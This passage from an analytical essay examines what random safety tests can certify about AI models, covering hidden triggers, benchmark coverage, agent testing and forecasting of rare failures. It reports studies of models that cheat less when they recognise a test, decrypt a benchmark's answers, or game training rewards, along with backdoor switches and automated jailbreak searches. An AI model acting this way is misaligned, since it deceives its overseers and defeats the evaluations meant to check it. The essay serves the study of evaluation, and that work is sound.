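With probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the tests contains a trigger. The tester then sees the same results from both models and must give both the same estimate, although their true losses in use differ by δ′L. The two errors add up to at least δ′L, so they average at least δ′L/2. This gives a lower bound of (δ′L/2)(1 − ε)ᵐ on the average error, twice Srivastava's figure. Srivastava loses the factor of two by first turning the estimate into a choice between the two models.

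With ε = 0.0001, δ′ = 0.1, L = 1 and m = 1,000, Srivastava's bound is about 0.023 and the sharper one about 0.045. If the unsafe model fails on every trigger and nowhere else, it passes all 1,000 tests 90% of the time. The tester then certifies a failure rate of at most 0.3% under the test distribution, which is correct because the true rate there is 0.01%. In use, however, the model fails 10% of the time.

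More tests help if the trigger is not too rare. With 30,000 tests, Srivastava's bound falls to about 0.0012, but for a trigger that appears in one test input in a million, the bound is still 0.024.

### What adaptive queries and access to the model add

Srivastava also considers a tester who chooses each query in light of earlier answers. The bound for this adaptive tester is

(εL/4)(1 − mε),

which is about 0.00002 with the same numbers, a thousand times smaller than before.

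The proof places the triggers at random in the domain, so any query hits one with probability ε. But inputs in use also hit one with probability ε on average, so the triggers are as rare in use as in testing. A tester who ignored the unsafe model and reported the safe model's loss would be off by only εL on average. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an adaptive tester can miss a failure that is common in use, even though the paper's abstract refers to limits on every black-box evaluator.

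A large gap between ε and δ′ can arise without privileged information, such as a secret key held by whoever deploys the model. Srivastava acknowledges the difference but concludes that such information is necessary. On an infinite domain, any plan with a limited number of queries leaves some input x* with almost no chance of being tested. Suppose the unsafe model misbehaves only at x*, and x* makes up a share δ′ of use. A tester who knows nothing about use will almost always get the same answers from the safe and unsafe models, so the expected error for one of them is at least close to δ′L/2. But a tester who knows that customers drive in snow can test the car in snow.

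Testers may be unable to find a trigger even if they know it exists. Cryptographic work has shown that, under standard assumptions, no efficient testing can find certain planted triggers.

The paper's remedy is white-box access. The evaluator has a probe that uses the model's internals to detect, with some errors, whether an input is a trigger. But this evaluator is also allowed to sample from the use distribution, unlike the black-box testers, and that accounts for much of the advantage. To estimate the loss to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, Srivastava's formula requires nearly a million samples from each distribution, even with a perfect probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, a black-box tester who could draw inputs from actual use and judge the outputs would need 18,445 samples.

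The proof also has a gap, because it measures the loss on triggers as if every test input were informative, when only a share ε of them contain a trigger. If ε is one in a billion, a million test inputs will almost certainly contain none. A perfect probe could then show that triggers are common in use, but not whether they do any harm. A probe can still be valuable when judging outputs is expensive, because it can count triggers in recorded inputs without a judge.

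### Users who search for failures

Some users want the model to fail, and a certificate protects against them only if they search at random. If the failure rate is at most u, someone who tries k inputs from the test distribution finds a failure with probability at most ku. After a million clean tests, 1,000 such tries have at most a 0.3% chance of finding a failure. If 1,000 people each make 1,000 tries, the bound on the chance that at least one succeeds is 300%, so the certificate no longer offers any protection.

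Most attackers do better than random guessing. *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) describes earlier work that automated the search for text that makes a model answer requests it should refuse. Prompts found on one model can also work on others.

A successful prompt can then spread. If its share of use rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, it becomes a million times as likely, even though the model hasn't changed. The failure rate now depends on how many people know the prompt and want to use it, which an average over ordinary prompts doesn't measure.

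Likewise, an attacker who has found one input in the square-root routine's hidden interval can send that input every time, and the routine will fail on every call.

### Models that recognise a test

Signs of testing can trigger different behavior in a model. A model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test would pass a random test of any length if every test input looked that way.

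Several results from 2026 show that language models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

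These scores measure what a model can do when asked, which may exceed what it notices unprompted. They also depend on the questions, and some models scored up to 0.08 lower with a fixed set than with questions chosen for each model. The real transcripts came from public collections, so they don't match any one company's traffic. Still, a score of 0.89 is possible only if the total variation distance between the two collections is at least 0.53, which is far too large for the bound based on τ to be useful.

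*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, South China Morning Post, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models. A model that recognises a test can also exploit it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model identified the web-research benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

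A model's ability to recognise a test matters for a certificate only if the model behaves differently when it does so. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. In one experiment, Anthropic suppressed a pattern in a model's activations that represented being tested. According to the system card quoted by Ivanov in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, while random control patterns had much smaller effects. The rise is good evidence that recognising the test was improving the model's results.

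A small test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The author calls the work tentative and chose the benchmark sentence because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

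In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic linked the model's internal sense of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or in which direction.

A test can also make a model look less safe than it is. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results a lot, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving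 them in opposite directions. This fits the result for Fable 5.2, since the added sentence also named what the benchmark measured.

We can work out how much recognition weakens a certificate in a simple case. Suppose a model never fails on inputs it takes for tests and fails at rate q on all others. It recognises a share a of the tests, and mistakes a share b of real uses for tests. Its failure rate is then (1 − a)q in testing and (1 − b)q in use, so the rate in use is higher by a factor of

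(1 − b)/(1 − a).

If a is 90% and b is 20%, the factor is 8, and a certificate of 0.03% still limits failures in use to 0.24%. If a is 99.9% instead, the factor is 800 and the limit is 24%. The certificate therefore keeps some value when recognition is imperfect, but the limit weakens sharply as a approaches 100%. The scores from Li and colleagues don't determine a and b, and a real model may recognise some kinds of test every time and others never.

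### Drawing the tests from actual use

The obvious remedy is to test on the inputs that users send, which brings r close to 1 and makes the tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes recent real conversations with identifying details removed, keeps the opening of each, and simulates how the new model would continue.

Test inputs can't match use perfectly, because later inputs in a conversation depend on earlier outputs, so each new model has its own use distribution. The recorded part of the conversation also has the style of the model that wrote it. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote it explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like a real conversation seemed, and that replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect.

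A model can pass a short test and still fail on a long task, because the test ends before the later situations arise. OpenAI paused internal use of one long-running model after incidents, and concluded that evaluations should match real use in both length and content. It then built tests from the failures it had seen, and reports that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in use. But these tests can't support a certificate, because they are not random draws.

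Few testers can use real conversations. OpenAI notes that companies usually can't share them with academics or independent safety organisations because the conversations are private. An outside tester may therefore run a flawless random test and still have no way to estimate r.

A developer also can't easily check in advance whether a test is realistic enough. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that any indirect measure of whether a model recognises tests, such as a probe or a reading of its written reasoning, must be validated against the model's behaviour in deployment. If the worry is that the model will do something catastrophic once deployed, that evidence comes too late.

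### Does good behaviour identify the policy behind it?

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that passing a behavioural test does not establish how a model will act in use. The main theorem concerns policies, the complete rules by which models choose their actions. It assumes that the evaluator sees only finitely many situations, that a policy can depend on cues correlated with being tested, and that two different policies agree in every tested situation but differ elsewhere. No behavioural test limited to those situations can then tell the two policies apart.

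The last assumption already includes nearly all of the conclusion, as it did for the correct square-root routine and g, which differ only at an untested input. The important question is whether such pairs exist among trained models.

A toy example shows how much failure rates could differ between testing and use. An agent has to cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping into lava. Every test layout has guardrails, but only half of the layouts in use do. One agent avoids lava everywhere, and the other avoids it only when it sees enough guardrails. In 100,000 simulated episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in testing and the second failed 0.008% of the time. In use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second failed 48.4% of the time.

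The second agent failed eight times in testing, so the exact binomial bound would certify a failure rate of at most 0.014%. The tests never included layouts without guardrails, so no finite r can turn that figure into a bound on the failure rate in use. But removing the guardrails from a few test layouts would reveal the problem almost at once. The example shows the danger of relying on one fixed set of tests, which a tester can avoid by varying the conditions.

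Santos-Grueiro also built a real model with a switch by training a small version of Meta's Llama on about 1,500 examples. It learned to print one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. On new prompts with the original instructions, it printed the right label every time. With reworded instructions, it printed the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and neither label in two thirds of them.

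The experiment shows that a language model can hold such a policy and that ordinary training methods can produce it. Santos-Grueiro also uses it to answer the objection that training favours simple policies over conditional ones, but this answer is weak because the training examples rewarded the switch directly. The experiment does not show whether a switch would arise from data that did not reward one, and the failure on reworded instructions suggests that this switch was fragile.

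A more encouraging result from Santos-Grueiro is that a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use only to the extent that its inputs reveal which setting it is in. If they reveal I nats of information (complete certainty is about 0.69), the total variation distance between the model's actions in the two settings is at most √(2I). This bound guarantees a distance below 0.001 only if I is below 0.0000005, which is far below what any existing test achieves.

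### Is safety testing an illusion?

The philosopher Arvan (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American. He calls alignment "a fool's errand" and writes that safety testing can at best give an illusion that the problem is solved.

Arvan argues that a language model can receive endlessly many prompts in endlessly many situations, and researchers can observe only a tiny part of them. No test has shown what a model does with real power over humanity, because no model has had it. He compares two functions a model might have learned: to tell humans the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie. Everything observed before that moment fits both functions, so he concludes that no research could have distinguished them in time.

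Prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so there are countably many of them, not uncountably many as Arvan says, but the argument needs only infinitely many. The date is also a poor example of a trigger for failures that tests miss, because a model learns the date from its inputs and a tester can enter a false one. Real power is a better example, because testers can only simulate it and a capable model might notice the simulation.

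Arvan is right that if a model's behaviour depends on a condition testers can't reproduce convincingly, no number of passed tests can rule out misbehaviour under that condition. His argument fails when he extends it to research that reads a model's internals, because such research isn't limited to a sample of behaviour. For a small enough network, researchers can use the weights to determine what the output will be over an entire continuous region.

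Random tests can provide evidence for a universal claim even when they can't prove it. Suppose an assessor begins with a 60% probability that a model is sound, 30% that it fails once in 1,000 ordinary uses, and 10% that it fails only in conditions the tests don't reproduce. After 5,000 clean tests, the probability of the ordinary fault drops from 30% to about 0.3%, and the probability that the model is sound rises from 60% to about 85%.

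The same tests raise the probability of the hidden fault from 10% to 14%. A sound model and one with a hidden fault both pass every time, so their odds stay at six to one, and no number of tests of this kind can raise the probability of soundness above 86%. The reply therefore shows that "illusion" is the wrong word, since the assessor has learned a great deal about ordinary use, but it doesn't answer Arvan's worry about the remaining 14%. To reduce that probability, the assessor needs new test conditions or a different kind of evidence.

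Arvan proposes to manage AI as societies manage people, through police, military and social incentives. This remedy has the same weakness, because our only evidence that deterrence works is past behaviour. A system that obeys until it can defeat the police fits the same record as one that always obeys. So if finite evidence is worthless for testing, it is also worthless for judging whether deterrence will keep working.

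Spelda and Stritecky offer a different defence, which is that nobody can efficiently calculate, or even approximate, how many mistakes a model will make on restricted requests if its safe responses are hidden. They argue that attackers face the same difficulty, so testing and repairing the model would still benefit honest users more. Their conclusion about repair is sensible, but it is doubtful that attackers are equally limited. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, not a count of the mistakes, and automated searches already find such prompts.

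A stronger reply is that learned functions are more regular than the worst case. The proofs allow a model to fail on any set of inputs, including a single prompt chosen to escape the tester. Srivastava says the bounds don't imply that typical trained models contain hidden triggers. Real failures often follow patterns, as one model's errors on the juggling problem did, so a tester who finds a few can predict where others are.

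This makes a switch tied to an arbitrary date unlikely unless somebody plants it. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a switch tied to being watched, because training also rewards models for doing well on tasks that someone grades. A rule such as "take the shortcut unless the grader is looking for it" is simple, and Fable 5.2's behaviour in peralice's experiment came close to it. Regularity is a good reason to expect that most behaviour seen in varied tests will carry over to use. But nobody has turned it into a value of r, and without one the certificate still covers only the test distribution.

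## What have sampled tests established about actual AI models?

Most public safety benchmarks for language models are fixed lists of prompts that people wrote or selected, so there is often no test distribution for a certificate to cover. A few recent studies have instead drawn their tests at random, and some could check the results against the truth.

### Clean runs on public benchmarks

Kaur calculates how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would get through eight widely used test suites without producing any. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts, AdvBench has 520 and the largest suite has 2,100. The table gives the chance of no harmful answers if the prompts were independent draws.

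| True harm rate | 313 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.3% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96.9% | 94.9% | 81.1% |

AdvBench would almost always catch a model that fails once in 100 prompts but would usually miss one that fails once in 1,000. Kaur assumed these harm rates, so the table shows what the benchmarks can detect, not how safe any model is.

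If a model gives no harmful responses to AdvBench's 520 prompts, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. This result barely distinguishes between rates well below that bound. Someone who thought that harm rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 were equally likely before the test would still give the higher rate a 44% chance afterward. Comparing two models takes many more prompts. A tester needs about 3,679 for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%.

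But nobody drew AdvBench's prompts from a distribution. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a run with no failures shows that its failure rate on those 520 prompts is zero, and no confidence level is needed. The 0.57% bound then applies to other prompts only under an added assumption.

If the model's answers are partly random, each prompt has its own failure rate. One clean answer to each of the 520 prompts then shows with 95% confidence that these rates average at most 0.57%, even if they differ from prompt to prompt. This bound covers only new answers to the same 520 prompts, most of which few users will ever send.

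People usually go further and treat the list as a sample of all the harmful requests its authors might have written. Nobody can draw from that distribution, and the prompts would hardly be independent anyway, since benchmark authors reuse templates. Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as close to one another as to the real queries. The benchmark prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

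A developer could remove much of the difficulty by writing a large pool of prompts and drawing the test from it at random, and the certificate would then cover the pool.

### A pool of 4,096 prompts

Feng and Stiller built such a pool and ran every prompt in it, so they could compare what a random sample would find with the result for the whole pool. They fine-tuned the open models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B to memorise fictitious 16-character secrets and then to refuse to reveal them. Each prompt combined a role, a request, an output format and a kind of pressure, with eight options for each, which makes 8⁴ = 4,096 prompts. The judge checked the output for the secret in plain text or a common encoding. Of 48 pairs of a secret and a fine-tuned model, 30 leaked on at least one prompt.

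Suppose w of the N prompts leak, and a tester picks B different prompts at random. The chance of missing every leak is

C(N − w, B)/C(N, B),

where C(N, B) is the number of ways to choose B prompts from N. The formula simply gives the share of possible samples that contain no leaking prompt. With 256 prompts out of 4,096, the tester misses a single leaking prompt 93.75% of the time, because that is the share of the pool left untested. The tester misses all of ten leaking prompts about 52% of the time, and all of 46 about 5% of the time.

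A random sample of 256 prompts would miss all of a pair's leaks 41.06% of the time, averaged over the 30 leaking pairs. Most of the misses come from the 13 pairs that leaked on seven prompts or fewer.

The tester's certificate can still be true after such a miss. After 256 clean prompts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts leak, or about 1.1%. (Independent draws, which can pick the same prompt twice, would give 47.) That limit of 46 holds for a pair with only seven leaking prompts, even though those seven can reveal its secret.

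Adapting to earlier results didn't make a first leak easier to find. One selection rule favoured the kinds of prompt that had already leaked. In a typical trial with 256 prompts, it found an average of about 28% of a pair's leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random choice, but it missed every leak for 43% of the pairs.

Even testing every prompt in the pool didn't fully settle which pairs could leak. When Feng and Stiller ran the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, 31 pairs leaked instead of 30. In 342 of the 2,658 cases where a prompt caused a leak under at least one method, it did so under only one. So the function a tester certifies includes how the computer runs the model. An automated search that wrote its own prompts also extracted a secret from a pair that had passed all 4,096 prompts when they were run one at a time.

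The secrets were planted and both models come from one family, so 41% is not an estimate of how often audits of commercial models miss leaks.

### One prompt, many answers

Feng and Stiller always took the model's most likely answer, but many deployed models vary their answers. Angell and colleagues tested five open models on StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

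Mistakes by the judge, another AI model, may explain some of the increase. If the judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a request that gets only safe answers still has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 answers. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo. Unless it makes far more mistakes on Llama's answers, wrong flags can't account for most of the 74%.

For a prompt with no observed failures, the exact binomial bound gives an upper limit on the failure rate but a lower limit of zero. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a lower limit above zero without waiting for a failure to turn up by chance.

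A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If a search finds several different harmful answers, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the chance of harm. This bound is certain, so it has no confidence level. Any harmful answers the search missed could only raise the total. To find harmful answers quickly, the search uses the model's internal activations to pick the most promising partial answers. Once the judge rejects a partial answer, every continuation of it counts as harmful.

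In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B how to make an explosive and allowed each method 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling found no harmful answers and gave an upper bound of 5.2% on their rate. The search proved that the rate was at least four in 10 million. At that rate, a tester would need more than two million random answers on average to see one harmful answer. For Phi-4 and a similar question, the upper bound was 26% and the lower bound was about two in 100 trillion. The upper bounds are so high because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 70 answers from Llama and 12 from Phi-4.

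The method can therefore prove that a prompt is unsafe, but it doesn't improve the upper bound, which a safety certificate needs. In principle, adding up the probabilities of harmless answers would give a guaranteed upper bound too, but it would be low only if the search covered nearly all of the model's possible output.

The method also requires access to the model's internals and covers one prompt at a time. In several experiments the judge only checks for words from a short list, so the bound applies to the chance that such a word appears, whether or not the answer would help anyone do harm.

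### What counts as one test of an agent?

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and each step depends on the ones before it. If a tester watches 100 attempts of 50 steps each, the 5,000 steps are not 5,000 independent tests. The simplest solution is to start each attempt fresh and count it as one test.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) do this for programs that control simulated robots. An attempt fails if the robot exceeds a safety limit or doesn't complete its task, because counting only safety violations would reward a robot that stops at once. They ran each program 10,000 times at each of several levels of noise in the robot's sensors and movements. They accepted a program at a given level only if the exact binomial bound on its failure rate was at most 5%.

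GS and colleagues rejected one program for driving a simulated car because the upper bound on its failure rate without noise was 5.10%, although it failed in 4.60% of tests. They were checking nine noise levels, so they divided the permitted chance of error by nine, which raised the bound. For a single noise level at 90% confidence, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the program would have passed. In another task, a program failed in 2.9% of attempts without noise and 68% with the most noise, so a certificate for one level would be worthless at the other.

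They also used Hoeffding's inequality to find a lower bound on the average reward, the score that measures how well the robot does its task. For one program the average was 21.7 and the lower bound was −278. The margin of 300 is only 1.5% of the range that the calculation allows for a single attempt, but that range is about 20,000 points wide. A bound so far below the observed average is of no practical use. (The robots were simulated, and the researchers trained each program only once.)

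Testing an agent on a whole task is inefficient when it almost never succeeds. This is common in tests of dangerous abilities, where the developer hopes to rule out success. Some developers therefore divide the task into milestones, prepare a starting point for each, and test the agent from there.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what such tests can certify. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten tests at each. At 97.5% confidence, its chance of passing all four in a row is then at most 0.088⁴, or about six in 100,000, which it reaches if its chance at each milestone is 8.8%. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have shown only that its chance of success is at most 8.8%.

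In use, the agent may retry after failing, so the risk depends on how much progress it loses with each failure. If a failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts at individual milestones, such a run can start in at most B − 3 places, so the chance that the agent completes the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress after each failure, any four successes are enough, and the same 40 tests certify a risk below 1% for only ten attempts.

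The calculation assumes that nothing earlier in a run raises the agent's chance of passing a milestone above its chance from the prepared starting point. Suppose instead that the agent finds a brilliant strategy in 5% of its runs and passes every milestone in those runs. Each milestone test then succeeds 5% of the time, and so does the whole task, but multiplying the four rates gives about six in a million. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests do not check this assumption, and they cite earlier work in which milestone estimates were below the true success rate. Their record of 40 failures comes from a 2024 evaluation of Google's Gemini 1.0 models, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence about current agents.

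The same question about what to count arises when people attack a model by hand. Kaur treats an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, as having run one trial. If the expert would succeed 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark on which the two models' harm rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a harmful reply, to cut the odds as much. The expert's success rates here are illustrative. A real tester would have to measure the rate for dangerous models on a model known to be dangerous, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports it.

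### Forecasting failures from near-failures

When a prompt passes a test, repeated sampling can measure how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near-failures to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more prompts than anyone tested.

Let q be the highest chance of a harmful answer among n prompts. The forecast assumes that −ln q falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose tests find that q is e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, for 100 prompts and e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, for 1,000. This tenfold increase in n halves −ln q, so the forecast for q is e⁻², or 14%, for 10,000 prompts and e⁻¹, or 37%, for 100,000, even though no tested prompt exceeded 1.8%.

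The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values of many random quantities follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues fit one of these patterns to the ten highest values in the test.

Researchers tested the forecasting method on Claude models from 2024, using generated requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. In most experiments they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low.

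The forecasts are useful for deciding where to look harder, but they are far from a certificate. They have no margin of error, and they assume that test prompts and real prompts have the same distribution. The experiments extended the trend by at most a factor of 1,000, which is far short of the scale at which people use popular models.

A deeper weakness is that the method works only if rare failures follow the same trend as near-failures. A planted trigger could cause a failure every time while every other prompt stayed safe. The test would then contain no near-failures, and the forecast would underestimate the risk of failure.

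Angell and colleagues extrapolate similarly from their faster estimates for each prompt, and report accurate predictions of average and worst-case harm on prompts they had not tested. They also find that harmless rewording can change a prompt's chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the request in general.

Near-failures can also help a tester who sees only the model's outputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study extremely long or repetitive answers. They run a batch of random prompts and keep a fixed share, such as the worst tenth. They then vary those prompts slightly, keeping only variants that are at least as bad, until they have a full batch again. They repeat this in stages to reach worse and worse answers. If they keep a tenth each time and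 20% of the batch counts as failures after three stages, the estimated failure rate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

One study used a staged method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give excessively long answers, and reports that the method can work with as few as 200 runs. An ordinary random test with no failures in 200 runs could only have shown that the rate was below about 1.5%. However, the staged method gives an estimate, not a guaranteed bound, and it depends on failures that get worse gradually. Answer length works because it can be measured in tokens, but a secret that leaks either completely or not at all has no intermediate stages to guide the search.

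The prompts are also artificial. The method turns random numbers into tokens, position by position, so the prompts may not read like anything a person would write. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their probabilities as a way to compare models, not as failure rates in actual use.

### Forecasts checked against real use

Developers can check simulated deployment more directly, because they can count the same failures after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models.

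When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model, the simulations predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. This is good evidence that results from random samples of real conversations carry over to actual use. Overall, though, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model worked about as well as the simulations, because many of the rates hardly changed.

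The worst error was for "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for a way models had learned to game their training rewards. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real settings, such as tools that behaved differently, and not to a change in what users asked. A larger sample from the same simulation would not have corrected it.

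The same AI judge marked the simulated and the real answers, so its blind spots affect both rates. The comparison also leaves out business customers and conversations with attached files.

Outside testers can use public collections of conversations instead. The researchers tried one called WildChat and found its predictions weaker but still informative.

### How developers report clean results

If a developer reports only that a model produced "no harmful outputs", readers have to work out what rate of harmful outputs the test could have ruled out. In a preliminary review of nine developer reports published between 2023 and May 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of harmful outputs and trials. None of the reports gave the correlation between trials, so readers could not adjust for repeated templates.

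Kaur proposes a standard form for reporting such tests. It includes the kind of harm, what counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of answers per prompt, the estimated correlation and the upper bound. Developers already have most of this information. For a run on AdvBench with no failures, using a model that varies its answers, they could write: "No harmful answers in 520 trials, one per prompt; with 95% confidence, the average failure rate on these prompts is at most 0.57%."

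Even complete figures would not bound the failure rate in use if the developer chose the prompts for their difficulty. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, include results on "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers used these results to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, and were right 54% of the time. Predictions from simulated deployment were right 92% of the time on the same categories. The researchers suggest that system cards should also publish forecasts of real failure rates and, after release, how accurate they were, which would let readers judge the next forecast by the developer's record.

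Testing more prompts is not a practical solution for very rare harms. If p is below about one in 72,000 and the limit is 100,000 prompts, a test with no harmful responses cannot halve the odds that a model's harm rate is p rather than p/2. In such cases, Kaur wants the developer to state that clean tests cannot certify the model and to name the other evidence it is relying on.
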